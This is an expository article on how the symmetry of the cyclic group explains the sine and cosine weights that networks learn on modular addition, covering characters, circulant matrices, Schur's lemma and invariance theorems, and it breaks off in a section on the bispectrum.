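# Cyclic group symmetry as the explanation of Fourier features in networks trained on modular addition

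## Modular addition, the trained network and Fourier modes

Modular addition adds two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and subtracts p if the total is p or more, so on a clock with five hours, 3 + 4 = 2. In machine learning it serves as a small test problem, in which a neural network receives the pair (a, b) and has to predict c = (a + b) mod p. The full table has only p² entries (12,769 for p = 113), and the experimenter knows the rule that generates it, which makes the problem useful for studying what a network has computed. Experimenters usually choose an odd prime for p, and p means an odd prime below.

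The weights of networks trained on this table start out random and tend to end up as sine and cosine waves over the p inputs. One explanation holds that this outcome is unavoidable because the task is symmetric under the cyclic group, and sine and cosine waves are the elementary components associated with that group.

*Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) traces interest in the problem to 2022, when Power and colleagues trained transformers on modular arithmetic. Accuracy on unseen pairs sometimes jumped from chance to near-perfect long after the networks had memorised their training pairs. This delayed jump, called grokking, led people to look inside the networks.

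### The network

The simplest network that learns the table has one hidden layer and no bias terms. It receives a and b as one-hot vectors: the number a becomes a list of p entries with a 1 in position a and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying a one-hot vector by a weight matrix just picks out one column, so a hidden neuron amounts to two lists of p numbers, u for the first input and v for the second. On the pair (a, b) it computes

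σ(u(a) + v(b)),

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function. A third list, w, distributes the neuron's output over the p possible answers. Adding up all neurons j gives each candidate answer c a score,

score(c) = Σ_j w_j(c) · σ(u_j(a) + v_j(b)),

and the network's prediction is the c with the highest score. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, write the same network in matrix form as W σ(U e_a + V e_b), with e_a and e_b for the one-hot vectors. With N hidden neurons it has 3Np weights.

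Most papers take σ to be either the ReLU, max(x, 0), which is standard in practice, or the square, x², which makes the algebra tractable. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses the ReLU for most of its experiments and the square for its theory. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent on a loss that penalises wrong scores, often with weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights. Some experimenters train on all p² pairs, while others train on a random fraction and test on the rest.

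The outcome is puzzling because the inputs are one-hot encoded. The vectors for 3 and 4 are exactly as far apart as the vectors for 3 and 90, so the encoding contains no information about which numbers are neighbours. Smooth weights would be unsurprising if a and b were given to the network as quantities. With one-hot inputs, u is a list of p numbers that can be set independently, so any regularity it acquires must come from the answers in the table.

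### What researchers found in the weights

Edelman and colleagues train the one-hidden-layer network on the full table for p = 71 and plot the weights during training. With ReLU neurons, each list u becomes periodic, with almost all of its strength at a single frequency, though the curve stays somewhat jagged. With squaring neurons, each u approaches a pure sinusoid. The output weights do the same, and each neuron's input and output weights share one frequency.

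The discovery came earlier that year, in a more complicated network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models, on 30% of the pairs for p = 113. There are 56 possible frequencies at that size. The matrix that encodes the inputs had appreciable weight at six of them, and the later layers made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 433 of the 512 hidden neurons, a simple formula in a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activity. Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network relied on these frequencies. The loss rose sharply when they deleted any one of the five from the network's scores. It fell by 70% when they kept only those five, so the rest had been mildly harmful noise.

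The same month, *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) reported sinusoidal weights in the stripped-down network described above, with squaring neurons, a squared-error loss and plain gradient descent. Gromov used no weight decay or other explicit regularisation, whereas Nanda and colleagues had reported that their transformers never grokked without some form of regularisation. Both reports can be right, since the set-ups differ in architecture, loss and optimiser, but Gromov's runs show that weight decay is not necessary for sinusoidal weights.

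The pattern has since been found in other kinds of network. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, found it in a network that receives the two numbers one at a time. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features in an image-generating model for which each number is a picture. These networks have little in common except the addition table they learn, which is the best reason to look for the cause there.

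### Groups, characters and the Fourier transform

A group is a set with a rule that combines any two elements into an element of the set. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must leave every element it is combined with unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The numbers 0 to p − 1 under addition modulo p form the cyclic group Z_p, called cyclic because repeatedly adding 1 reaches every element and returns to the start. The identity is 0, and in Z_5 the inverse of 2 is 3.

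A representation of a group assigns an invertible matrix ρ(x) to each element x so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For Z_p this means ρ(x + y) = ρ(x)ρ(y). A representation is irreducible if there is no smaller nonzero subspace that all its matrices map into itself, so it can't be split into smaller representations. The order of addition in Z_p doesn't matter, so the matrices ρ(x) all commute. Over the complex numbers, these commuting matrices share eigenvectors, and each shared eigenvector spans a one-dimensional subspace that all of them preserve. Every irreducible representation of Z_p therefore assigns a 1 × 1 matrix, or a single complex number, to each x. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) explains that groups in which order does matter need larger matrices.

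A function χ that assigns a nonzero complex number to each x and satisfies χ(x + y) = χ(x)χ(y) is a character. (For larger matrices, mathematicians use the word for the trace; for 1 × 1 matrices there is no difference.) It is easy to find all the characters of Z_p. Since every x is a sum of ones, χ(x) = χ(1)^x, so the value at 1 settles the rest. Adding 1 to itself p times leads back to 0, where χ equals 1, so χ(1)^p = 1. Exactly p complex numbers have that property, and they give exactly p characters:

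χ_k(x) = exp(2πikx/p), for k = 0, 1, …, p − 1.

These are the Fourier modes, and the whole number k is the frequency. For p = 5 they are the following lists of numbers.

| k | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.309 + 0.951i | −0.809 + 0.588i | −0.809 − 0.588i | 0.309 − 0.951i |
| 2 | 1 | −0.809 + 0.588i | 0.309 − 0.951i | 0.309 + 0.951i | −0.809 − 0.588i |
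| 3 | 1 | −0.809 − 0.588i | 0.309 + 0.951i | 0.309 − 0.951i | −0.809 + 0.588i |
| 4 | 1 | 0.309 − 0.951i | −0.809 − 0.588i | −0.809 + 0.588i | 0.309 + 0.951i |

In any row, adding two inputs corresponds to multiplying their entries. For example, the entry at x = 1 times the entry at x = 2 equals the entry at x = 3.

The p modes are mutually orthogonal, so together they form a basis: every function g on Z_p, which is to say every list of p numbers, is a weighted sum of modes in exactly one way. The discrete Fourier transform computes the weights,

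ĝ(k) = Σ_x g(x) exp(−2πikx/p), and conversely g(x) = (1/p) Σ_k ĝ(k) exp(2πikx/p).

Any network's weights, even random ones, can therefore be written in Fourier modes, so doing this is not evidence that the network has learned Fourier features. The list (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), for example, has a transform equal to 1 at every frequency, so its power is spread evenly. The finding is that the power of trained weights is concentrated in few frequencies. Wang and colleagues measure this by excluding the constant mode and taking the share of the remaining power that falls on the strongest frequency. A pure sinusoid scores 1, while a list of 113 independent Gaussian random numbers scores about 0.08 on average.

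### Real weights

The networks have real weights, and apart from the constant one the modes are complex. In the table, the row k = 4 is the complex conjugate of the row k = 1, and row 3 is the conjugate of row 2. In general mode p − k is the conjugate of mode k. When g is real, its coefficients are conjugate in the same way, so the two modes always occur together, and their imaginary parts cancel. If ĝ(k)/p = r·exp(iφ), the pair contributes

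2r cos(2πkx/p + φ),

a cosine with an amplitude and a phase, or equivalently a mixture of cos(2πkx/p) and sin(2πkx/p). For p = 5 and k = 1 these two lists are (1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309) and (0, 0.951, 0.588, −0.588, −0.951).

For real weights, then, k and p − k count as one frequency, which leaves (p − 1)/2 nonzero frequencies, or 56 when p = 113. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) assumes p is odd because, when p is even, the frequency p/2 has no partner and needs separate formulas. Over the real numbers, the irreducible representation for nonzero k becomes a 2 × 2 matrix that rotates the plane by 2πkx/p, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) describes. It is irreducible because no line through the origin stays in place under all of these rotations.

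### How waves add numbers

Suppose a network could give every candidate answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

for some nonzero frequency k. The cosine reaches its maximum, 1, only when k(a + b − c) is a multiple of p. Because p is prime and k is not a multiple of p, that happens only when c = a + b mod p. So the right answer always wins. With p = 5, a = 3, b = 4 and k = 1, the scores for c = 0 to 4 are −0.809, 0.309, 1, 0.309 and −0.809, and the winner is 2.

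One frequency is enough in principle, but the margin is small when p is large. At p = 113, the correct answer scores 1 and the runner-up scores 0.998. Adding frequencies widens the margin because the cosines all equal 1 at the correct answer and partly cancel elsewhere. The sum of all (p − 1)/2 cosines equals (p − 1)/2 at c = a + b and −1/2 at every other c, so at p = 113 the correct answer scores 56 and every other answer scores −0.5. Trained networks fall at various points between these extremes. In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, a weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the scores.

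The remaining difficulty is that a neuron only ever sees u(a) + v(b), while the cosine of a sum requires products. The nonlinearity supplies them. Write θ for 2πk/p and, following Gromov, give one squaring neuron the weights u(a) = cos(θa + α), v(b) = cos(θb + β) and w(c) = cos(θc + γ). The square of u(a) + v(b) contains the cross term 2u(a)v(b), which equals

cos(θ(a + b) + α + β) + cos(θ(a − b) + α − β).

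Multiplying the first of these cosines by w(c) yields, among other things,

½ cos(θ(a + b − c) + α + β − γ).

If γ = α + β, the phases cancel in one term of the neuron's expansion, leaving exactly the score needed for the task. This relation among a neuron's three phases is called phase alignment. Every other term keeps a phase that depends on α and β, so across many neurons with different phases those terms largely cancel, while the useful ones add up. Gromov found that in trained networks α + β − γ was sharply peaked around zero. At equal width, the trained weights were more accurate than his formula with random phases, because training had arranged the phases so that the unwanted terms cancelled more completely.

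A transformer can form the same products with its attention and hidden layers. Edelman and colleagues point out that networks with sinusoidal weights can still combine those products by different procedures.

### The strong form of the symmetry explanation

The task is symmetric in that shifting a by s also shifts the correct answer by s, for any a and b. According to the strong form of the symmetry explanation, it follows that a network's weights must diagonalise the task in the group's irreducible representations. Diagonalising here means changing to coordinates in which the problem splits into pieces that do not interact, and for Z_p each piece is one Fourier mode.

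Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023) come close to this position in *Harmonics of Learning*. They argue that invariance to a group is the mechanism behind Fourier features in general, and they include modular-arithmetic networks among the cases to explain. They prove that, under stated conditions, the weights of an invariant network match the group's irreducible representations up to a linear transformation. Chughtai and colleagues hold that the learned Fourier modes are "better thought of" as irreducible representations, since networks trained on permutations learn features built from the representations of the permutation group.

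*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes a more cautious claim, that dependence on a + b "sharply constrains" the Fourier components that can carry weight. When a function g(a + b) is expanded in products χ_k(a)χ_l(b), only the p products with k = l, out of p² in total, can have nonzero coefficients. But g can be any function, including one spread over every frequency. The constraint also applies only to the network's total output, and the individual neurons that add up to that output need not satisfy it.

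The strong form of the claim conflates why Fourier modes can solve the task, why a network would have to use them, and why training arrives at them. The cosine score shows that Fourier modes can solve the task.

A network can get every training pair right without using Fourier modes. For its first 1,400 epochs, the transformer of Nanda and colleagues memorised its training pairs without using the five frequencies it would later depend on. Edelman and colleagues add that even the squaring network, which suits the product formula well, has weight settings that only memorise. The symmetry of addition is the same in these cases, so if anything forces Fourier modes, it must be the symmetry together with a further requirement on the network, such as the conditions in the theorem of Marchetti and colleagues or a limit on the size of the weights.

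A good solution may also exist without training reaching it. Zhao (2026) makes this caveat about his own account of the Fourier solution in *From Approximation to Emergence*, and Wang and colleagues make it the central point of their paper. In one experiment, they trained on 80% of the addition table with a tenth of the training labels corrupted, and varied only the weight decay. Without weight decay, the network fitted every training pair, including those with wrong labels, and scored zero on the held-out pairs. With a small amount, it got almost all of the held-out pairs right. With ten times that amount, training failed to converge.

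## How shift symmetry makes the addition table diagonal in Fourier modes

The addition table has a symmetry of its own, whatever a network does with it. Call (a, b, c) a correct triple if c = a + b mod p. Adding s to the first number and t to the second raises the answer by s + t, so the move

(a, b, c) → (a + s, b + t, c + s + t)

turns correct triples into correct triples and leaves wrong ones wrong. With p = 5, s = 1 and t = 3, it takes 3 + 4 = 2 to 4 + 2 = 1. There are p² of these moves, one for each choice of s and t.

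They determine the table almost completely. Suppose a table f satisfies f(a + s, b + t) = f(a, b) + s + t for all shifts. Setting a = b = 0 gives f(s, t) = f(0, 0) + s + t, which is addition plus a constant, and the single entry 0 + 0 = 0 fixes the constant. An argument from the shifts therefore starts with nearly everything there is to know about the task. (Multiplying a, b and c by the same number also preserves correct triples, and that further symmetry bears on the choice among frequencies.)

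### The shift matrix and its eigenvectors

Let S be the p × p matrix that shifts every entry of a list one place forward and moves the last entry to the front, so that (Sg)(x) = g(x − 1). S turns the one-hot vector e_a into e_{a+1}, so S^b turns e_a into e_{a+b}. The matrix S^b therefore represents the part of the addition table where the second number is b, and the matrices I, S, S², …, S^(p−1) together represent the whole table.

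An eigenvector of S is a nonzero list g that the shift merely multiplies by some number λ, its eigenvalue. The condition Sg = λg means g(x − 1) = λg(x), so g(x) = λ^(−x) g(0). As with the characters, returning to the start after p steps requires λ^p = 1, which leaves exactly p possible eigenvalues,

λ_k = exp(−2πik/p), for k = 0, 1, …, p − 1,

and the eigenvector for λ_k is exp(2πikx/p), the Fourier mode χ_k. All p eigenvalues differ, so each has only one eigenvector, up to a constant factor. Bamieh (2018), in *Discovering Transforms*, uses this calculation to arrive at the discrete Fourier transform without postulating it. Wang and colleagues take the same step for modular addition, because they want to derive the Fourier basis from the training data instead of assuming it.

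Now let M be any matrix that commutes with the shift, so that MS = SM. The (x, y) entry of SM is M(x − 1, y), and that of MS is M(x, y + 1). Since these are equal for all x and y, M(x − 1, y − 1) = M(x, y). The entries of M are therefore constant along its wrapped diagonals, which means M(x, y) = m(x − y) for some list m. Such a matrix is called circulant. Conversely, every circulant matrix is a weighted sum of powers of S, Σ_d m(d) S^d, and so commutes with S.

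Every circulant matrix also has the Fourier modes as eigenvectors. Because M and S commute,

S(Mχ_k) = M(Sχ_k) = λ_k (Mχ_k).

So S(Mχ_k) = λ_k Mχ_k. The only lists v that satisfy Sv = λ_k v are multiples of χ_k, so Mχ_k = μ_k χ_k for some number μ_k. Computing the product shows that μ_k is the discrete Fourier transform of m, the first column of M, at frequency k.

In Bamieh's general version of this lemma, only one of the two commuting matrices needs distinct eigenvalues, and here that matrix is S. M may have repeated eigenvalues, and then it has many eigenvectors besides the Fourier modes. The identity matrix is the extreme case, since it commutes with S and every nonzero list is an eigenvector of it.

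When p is prime, any nonzero shift could replace S, because each has p distinct eigenvalues. Modulo 6, however, a shift by two places has only three distinct eigenvalues, so commuting with it is a weaker condition than commuting with S.

### Schur's lemma

For any group, Schur's lemma describes the linear maps that commute with the group's action. Suppose a group acts irreducibly on two vector spaces V and W, and φ is a linear map from V to W that commutes with the action. Then φ is either zero or invertible. If V and W are the same finite-dimensional complex representation, φ is a multiple of the identity.

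For the first part, the vectors that φ sends to zero form a subspace that the group maps into itself. In an irreducible representation, such a subspace is either the whole space or just the zero vector. The same is true of the vectors that φ reaches in W, so φ is either zero or invertible. For the second part, φ has some complex eigenvalue λ. The map φ − λI also commutes with the group, but it is not invertible, because it sends some nonzero vector to zero. By the first part it must be zero, so φ = λI.

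To apply the lemma to Z_p, let the shifts act on lists of p complex numbers. Each Fourier mode spans a line that is an irreducible representation, and no two of these lines are equivalent because the shifts act on them by different characters. If M commutes with the shifts, then by the lemma it multiplies every vector on line k by a single number μ_k. M is therefore diagonal in the Fourier basis, as found above.

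The cyclic group is the simplest case of Schur's lemma for two reasons. Its irreducible representations are one-dimensional, which *An Elementary Introduction to Groups and Representations* derives from the lemma for every commutative group, and each occurs exactly once in the space of lists with one number per group element. In groups that need larger matrices, an irreducible representation of dimension d occurs d times, as Tian (2025) recalls in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, so a matrix that commutes with the group's action can mix the copies.

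Networks have real weights, though, and the second part of the lemma fails over the real numbers, as *Lie groups and Lie algebras* (2022) points out. The proof needs φ to have an eigenvalue, and a real matrix may have no real one. For each nonzero frequency, the shifts rotate the plane of cosines and sines, and a quarter turn of that plane commutes with all these rotations without being a multiple of the identity. A real circulant matrix can therefore rotate each of these planes as well as stretch it. Over the real numbers, shift symmetry picks out the line of constant lists and (p − 1)/2 planes, but no direction within any plane.

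### An example with p = 5

The circulant matrix with first row (4, 2, 1, 1, 2) is

| | y = 0 | y = 1 | y = 2 | y = 3 | y = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| x = 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| x = 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| x = 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Matrices like this arise when numbers that are close together on the circle are more alike than numbers that are far apart. Its defining list has m(0) = 4, m(1) = m(4) = 2 and m(2) = m(3) = 1, so its eigenvalues are

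μ_k = 4 + 4 cos(2πk/5) + 2 cos(4πk/5).

For k = 0 the eigenvalue is 10. For k = 1 and k = 4 it is 4 + 1.236 − 1.618 = 3.618, and for k = 2 and k = 3 it is 4 − 3.236 + 0.618 = 1.382. The five eigenvalues add up to 20, the sum of the diagonal entries, as they should.

The two smaller values occur twice because the matrix is symmetric, which makes the coefficients for k and −k equal. Shifts also explain this more directly. The cosine list of frequency 1 is (1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309). Multiplying it by the first row of the matrix gives 4 + 0.618 − 0.809 − 0.809 + 0.618 = 3.618, which is 3.618 times the first entry, and the other rows multiply their entries by the same factor. Shifting the cosine by one place gives a different list in the plane spanned by the cosine and sine of frequency 1. Since the matrix commutes with the shift, it must multiply the shifted list by 3.618 as well. The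 two lists span the plane, so the matrix multiplies everything in it by 3.618, including the sine and cos(2πx/5 + φ) for every phase φ.

Computing the eigenvectors of this matrix numerically will therefore give a pair of perpendicular waves for each frequency, with phases that depend on the software. Each eigenvector has a single frequency only because the eigenvalues 3.618 and 1.382 differ. If they were equal, any combination of frequency 1 and frequency 2 waves would also be an eigenvector, and the eigenvectors would no longer need to look like waves.

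### The Fourier expansion of the table

The addition table relates three numbers, so a single matrix can't hold it. Write 1[c = a + b] for the three-way array that is 1 at correct triples and 0 elsewhere. To expand it, start from the sum of all p modes at a number d,

Σ_k exp(2πikd/p).

If d = 0 mod p, every term is 1 and the sum is p. Otherwise the terms form a geometric series with ratio r = exp(2πid/p) ≠ 1, and the sum is (r^p − 1)/(r − 1) = 0. In the p = 5 table of modes, for instance, the column x = 4 adds up to 1 + 2(0.309) − 2(0.809) = 0. Setting d = a + b − c and dividing by p gives

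1[c = a + b] = (1/p) Σ_k exp(2πik(a + b − c)/p) = (1/p) Σ_k χ_k(a) χ_k(b) χ_k(−c).

Written with real numbers, this is 1/p plus 2/p times the sum of the (p − 1)/2 cosines cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). Zhao derives the same identity and notes that a network need not implement it literally.

An arbitrary three-way array needs p³ products χ_k(a) χ_l(b) χ_n(−c), with the three frequencies chosen independently. The addition table is diagonal in Fourier modes in the sense that it uses only the p products in which all three frequencies are equal. At p = 113, the table is an array of 1,442,897 entries, of which 12,769 are nonzero in the original coordinates and 113 in Fourier coordinates.

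The symmetry explains which products appear in the table. The move by s and t multiplies χ_k(a) χ_l(b) χ_n(−c) by χ_{k−n}(s) χ_{l−n}(t). The table doesn't change under the move, so a product can appear in it only if this factor is 1 for all s and t, which happens only when k = l = n. The same reasoning applies to any array that depends only on a + b − c, including one that gives partial credit for near misses. The weights of the remaining products depend on the array. For the addition table, they all equal 1/p.

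### Where "diagonal in Fourier modes" says little

This result also applies to the training data, but this doesn't explain anything about the weights. The input a is a random one-hot vector whose distribution doesn't change under shifts, so its covariance matrix is circulant and has the Fourier modes as eigenvectors.

If a is uniform on Z_p, the average of e_a e_aᵀ is I/p, and subtracting the mean gives the covariance

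(1/p)(I − J/p),

where J is the matrix of all ones. For p = 5, the first row is (0.16, −0.04, −0.04, −0.04, −0.04). The constant list has eigenvalue 0. Every list that sums to zero has eigenvalue 1/p, so apart from the constant direction the covariance is a multiple of the identity. The Fourier modes diagonalise it, but so does any other basis of the remaining space. The list (1, −1, 0, 0, 0), which is nothing like a wave, is as good an eigenvector as a cosine. An analysis that looks for the directions of greatest variance in the inputs has no reason to prefer either.

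The covariance of uniform one-hot inputs can't depend on the cyclic order of the numbers because the input distribution has too much symmetry. That distribution is unchanged by all p! reorderings of the numbers, only p of which are shifts. The covariance must therefore commute with every reordering, and only matrices of the form αI + βJ do.

The pairwise statistics of other data can also contain a cyclic order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) studies text in which how often two months occur together depends on the time between them. Those counts form a circulant matrix with unequal eigenvalues, as in the p = 5 example, and its eigenvectors come in sine and cosine pairs that also appear in word embeddings.

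In modular addition, one input alone gives no information about the answer. For a fixed a, the sum c = a + b (mod p) takes every value exactly once as b runs through all p values, so each c is equally likely given a. The same holds given b. When all p² pairs are present, any two of the three numbers are therefore statistically independent, although together they determine the third. Tian makes the same observation by grouping the pairs by their sum. With p = 5, the pairs that sum to 2 are (0, 2), (1, 1), (2, 0), (3, 4) and (4, 3). Each number occurs once in the first place and once in the second, as it does for every other sum. The average input is therefore the same for all answers, and linear discriminant analysis, which looks for directions that separate those averages, finds none.

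A linear model can do no better than uniform guessing. It scores each answer c as A(c, a) + B(c, b), with one table of weights for each input. Averaged over the whole addition table, the score of the correct answer equals the average score of all p answers, because each pair of a and c is correct for exactly one b. Together with the convexity of the loss, this implies that the cross-entropy (the average of minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer) can't fall below log p, the value for uniform guessing, which is 4.73 at p = 113.

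This limit applies to what a linear model learns by minimising the loss, and the model can express more than that. For example, if A(c, a) = ca − c²/2 and B(c, b) = cb, the total score peaks where c equals the ordinary sum a + b, so the model is right for every pair that doesn't wrap around, 15 of the 25 pairs at p = 5. But it is wrong on all the others, badly enough that its cross-entropy exceeds log p at any scale of the weights. Gradient descent on the full table would move the weights away from this solution.

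Experiments by Wang and colleagues agree with this. When they replaced the hidden layer's nonlinear function with σ(x) = x and trained on 80% of the table with some labels corrupted, the network could hardly learn even its training pairs. With squaring or ReLU neurons and suitable weight decay, it generalised well, but with tanh it did poorly on held-out pairs. They attribute the failure of tanh to the lack of a second-order term in its expansion around zero, because that term produces products u(a)v(b). ReLU has no such expansion at zero, so they had to treat it separately.

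They also report a side effect of the uniform pairwise statistics. Early in training, the loss on randomly labelled examples falls faster than the loss on correctly labelled ones, even though random labels follow no rule. In the full addition table, two examples that share a first number never share an answer, and the same holds for the second number. Random labels produce such matches by chance. At p = 113 with fully random labels, the expected number of matches is 25,312, counting each pair in both orders. When a tenth of the labels are random, a corrupted example matches about two others on average, and a correct one about 0.2. They argue that small random networks respond to these matches first because examples that share an input and an answer push the weights in the same direction.

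The input a and the answer c are exactly independent only in the full table. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the pairs at p = 113, so each a occurs with about 34 values of b and hence with about 34 different answers. The other 79 or so answers never occur with that a. The resulting relation between a and c is misleading, because the right answer to a held-out pair (a, b) never occurs with a in training, since only that b produces it. A model that relied on these counts would do worse than chance on new pairs.

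### The three-way statistics

The shifts reappear when a, b and c are considered together. For a fixed a, the table of how often each combination of b and c occurs, with c as the row and b as the column, has 1/p wherever c = a + b and 0 elsewhere. This is the matrix S^a/p. Wang and colleagues call these matrices joint probability signatures and obtain the Fourier modes as their common eigenvectors. For any a ≠ 0, the matrix has p distinct eigenvalues, so the Fourier modes are the only basis that diagonalises it, up to reordering and constant factors. Averaging over a destroys this structure because the shifts I, S, …, S^(p−1) add up to J, the matrix of all ones, so the pairwise table of b and c is flat.

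The effect on a neuron is easy to work out with squaring neurons. Take one neuron with weights u, v and w, and ask by how much it raises the correct answer's score above the average of all answers, averaged over the full table. The terms u(a)² and v(b)² each involve only one input, so they cancel for the same reason that a linear model fails. The product 2u(a)v(b) remains, and inserting the Fourier expansion gives

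(4/p³) Σ_k |û(k)| |v̂(k)| |ŵ(k)| cos(α_k + β_k − γ_k), for k = 1, …, (p − 1)/2,

where α_k, β_k and γ_k are the phases of u, v and w at frequency k. No term combines two different frequencies, and the gradient equations that Wang and colleagues derive for small weights separate in the same way. Each term is largest when α_k + β_k = γ_k, so the phase alignment that Gromov measured in trained networks is already the best arrangement for each frequency on its own.

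However, the sum does not restrict a neuron to one frequency. If u, v and w are each 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere, the neuron responds most strongly to the pair (0, 0) and adds only to the score of the answer 0, much as a memorising neuron would. Its Fourier coefficients all equal 1, so its phases are aligned at every frequency, and each frequency makes an equal positive contribution to the sum.

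## Theorems that derive Fourier weights from invariance

Marchetti and colleagues require a network's output to be invariant, meaning that it stays the same when the input shifts around the circle. This rules out a neuron that responds mostly to the pair (0, 0), because such a neuron treats one position on the circle differently from the others. They prove that a strict version of this requirement allows only Fourier modes as weights.

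The theorem concerns a neuron whose input is a signal x, a list of p numbers, one for each position on a circle, such as the brightness of p lamps arranged in a ring. The neuron has p complex weights W(g) and outputs σ(Wx), where Wx = Σ_g W(g)x(g). It is invariant if, for every signal x, it gives the same output for x and all its shifted copies.

Fourier weights can make the output invariant to cyclic shifts. If W = χ_k and σ(z) = |z|², shifting x by s places multiplies Wx by χ_k(s), which has modulus 1, so the output doesn't change. Conversely, under the theorem's conditions, only Fourier weights give an invariant output.

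### The proof for the cyclic group

The proof needs two properties of the network. A network with weights W maps the signal x to the output φ(W, x). One, the adjunction property, is that shifting the input has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way, φ(W, S^s x) = φ(S^(−s) W, x). Any neuron that starts with a weighted sum has this property, because the sum depends only on which weight multiplies which entry of the signal.

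The other property, which Marchetti and colleagues call unitary symmetries, is that the network's function determines its weights almost completely. If two weight lists have the same norm and give the same output on every signal, one must equal the other times a complex number of modulus 1. In a network with several neurons, this must hold for each neuron, though the factor may differ between neurons.

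Now suppose the output is invariant and the weights are not all zero. By adjunction, S^s W and W give the same output on every signal. They also have the same norm, since a shift only reorders the weights. Unitary symmetries therefore provide a number ρ(s) of modulus 1 with

S^s W = ρ(s) W.

Shifting by t and then by s gives S^(s+t) W = ρ(s)ρ(t) W, and applying the equation directly to a shift of s + t gives S^(s+t) W = ρ(s + t) W. Since W is not zero, ρ(s + t) = ρ(s)ρ(t), so ρ is a character. Setting s = 1 in the equation shows that W is an eigenvector of the shift matrix, so the weights are a Fourier mode times a constant.

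The substance of the theorem lies in unitary symmetries, which turn a fact about outputs into a fact about weights.

Theorem 10 in the paper generalizes the result to every finite group. For noncommutative groups, each neuron has a d × d matrix W(g) for each group element g, and the theorem gives W(g) = W′ρ(g)†, where ρ is an irreducible representation, † denotes the conjugate transpose and W′ is a fixed matrix. The theorem also requires the matrices W(g) to span the space of all d × d matrices, which is possible only if d² is at most the number of group elements. For Z_p, this condition means only that the weights are not all zero.

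The theorem does not determine the frequency of the weights. Marchetti and colleagues illustrate it with a logistic regressor on the cyclic group with d elements, whose weights they give as u·exp(−2πig/d), which has frequency 1. But the regressor's output depends only on |Wx|, so it is invariant with weights exp(−2πikg/d) for every k, including k = 0, where all the weights are equal.

### From one neuron to a layer

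Corollary 11 adds an assumption that produces the whole Fourier transform. Suppose a layer for Z_p has p neurons whose weight lists are mutually orthogonal, each with norm √p. By the theorem, each list is a Fourier mode times a number of modulus 1. Two neurons can't share a mode, because their lists would be multiples of each other and so not orthogonal. The p neurons therefore use each of the p modes exactly once.

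Trained networks are far from this arrangement. At p = 113, at most 113 nonzero lists can be mutually orthogonal, but the transformer of Nanda and colleagues had nearly four times that many single-frequency neurons and relied on only a few frequencies. If invariance explains the shape of these neurons' weights, it has to do so through Theorem 10, without the corollary.

Whether a network has unitary symmetries depends on σ. For a single neuron, Proposition 14 requires only that σ doesn't take the value σ(0) at any other point near 0. To see why, suppose W and W′ have equal norms and give the same output on every signal. For small signals x, the output is σ(0) exactly when Wx = 0, and also exactly when W′x = 0. Wx and W′x are therefore zero for the same small signals, so W′ is a multiple of W, and because their norms are equal, the factor has modulus 1. The squared modulus |z|² meets the condition,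 as do the sigmoid and the leaky ReLU (a ReLU with a small slope below zero) when applied to |z|. So does every non-constant holomorphic (complex-differentiable) function.

A σ that meets the condition can still rule out waves. For σ(z) = z², shifting the signal multiplies the output by r², where r^p = 1. Invariance requires r² = 1, and since p is odd, r = 1. All the weights are then equal, so the neuron computes the square of the signal's total. But a σ that depends only on |z| allows every frequency.

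Proposition 15 extends the result to deep networks with complex weights in the first layer and real numbers after that. The weight lists in the first layer must be mutually orthogonal, and σ must be twice differentiable with a nonzero mixed second derivative at 0. This holds for |z|² but not for the sigmoid of |z|, which has a kink there. Near the zero signal, the later layers must reduce to a weighted sum

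Σ_i a_i σ(W_i x) + b,

in which the coefficients a_i are nonzero and all different. The second derivatives of the output at the zero signal then form a matrix with eigenvectors given by the weight lists and eigenvalues proportional to the a_i. Because the eigenvalues differ, the function determines each weight list up to a factor. Marchetti and colleagues motivate these conditions by noting that ReLU layers are linear in pieces and that coefficients chosen at random are almost never equal.

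The requirement that the coefficients differ is essential. Suppose p neurons each read a different position of the signal, apply |z|², and have coefficient 1. The network outputs Σ_g |x(g)|², which no shift changes, but the individual neurons are not invariant. Each one's weight list has a single nonzero entry, so it is not a Fourier mode. Equal coefficients allow this for the same reason that equal eigenvalues could let the eigenvectors of the earlier p = 5 matrix mix frequencies.

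### Networks trained to be invariant

The theorem followed an experiment by Sanborn, Shewmake and colleagues (2022), in *Bispectral Neural Networks*. They wanted a network that removes the effect of shifts from a signal and nothing else. The power spectrum, which lists |x̂(k)|² for every k, removes too much. For p = 5, the signals (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (−0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) both have power 1 at every frequency, but neither is a shifted copy of the other. The bispectrum keeps more information by combining three coefficients,

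B(k, l) = x̂(k) x̂(l) x̂(k + l)*,

where the star denotes the complex conjugate. A shift multiplies the three factors by numbers whose product is 1, so B doesn't change. For the two signals above, B(1, 1) is 1 and −1, so the bispectrum distinguishes them. When none of a signal's Fourier coefficients is zero, its bispectrum determines it up to a shift.

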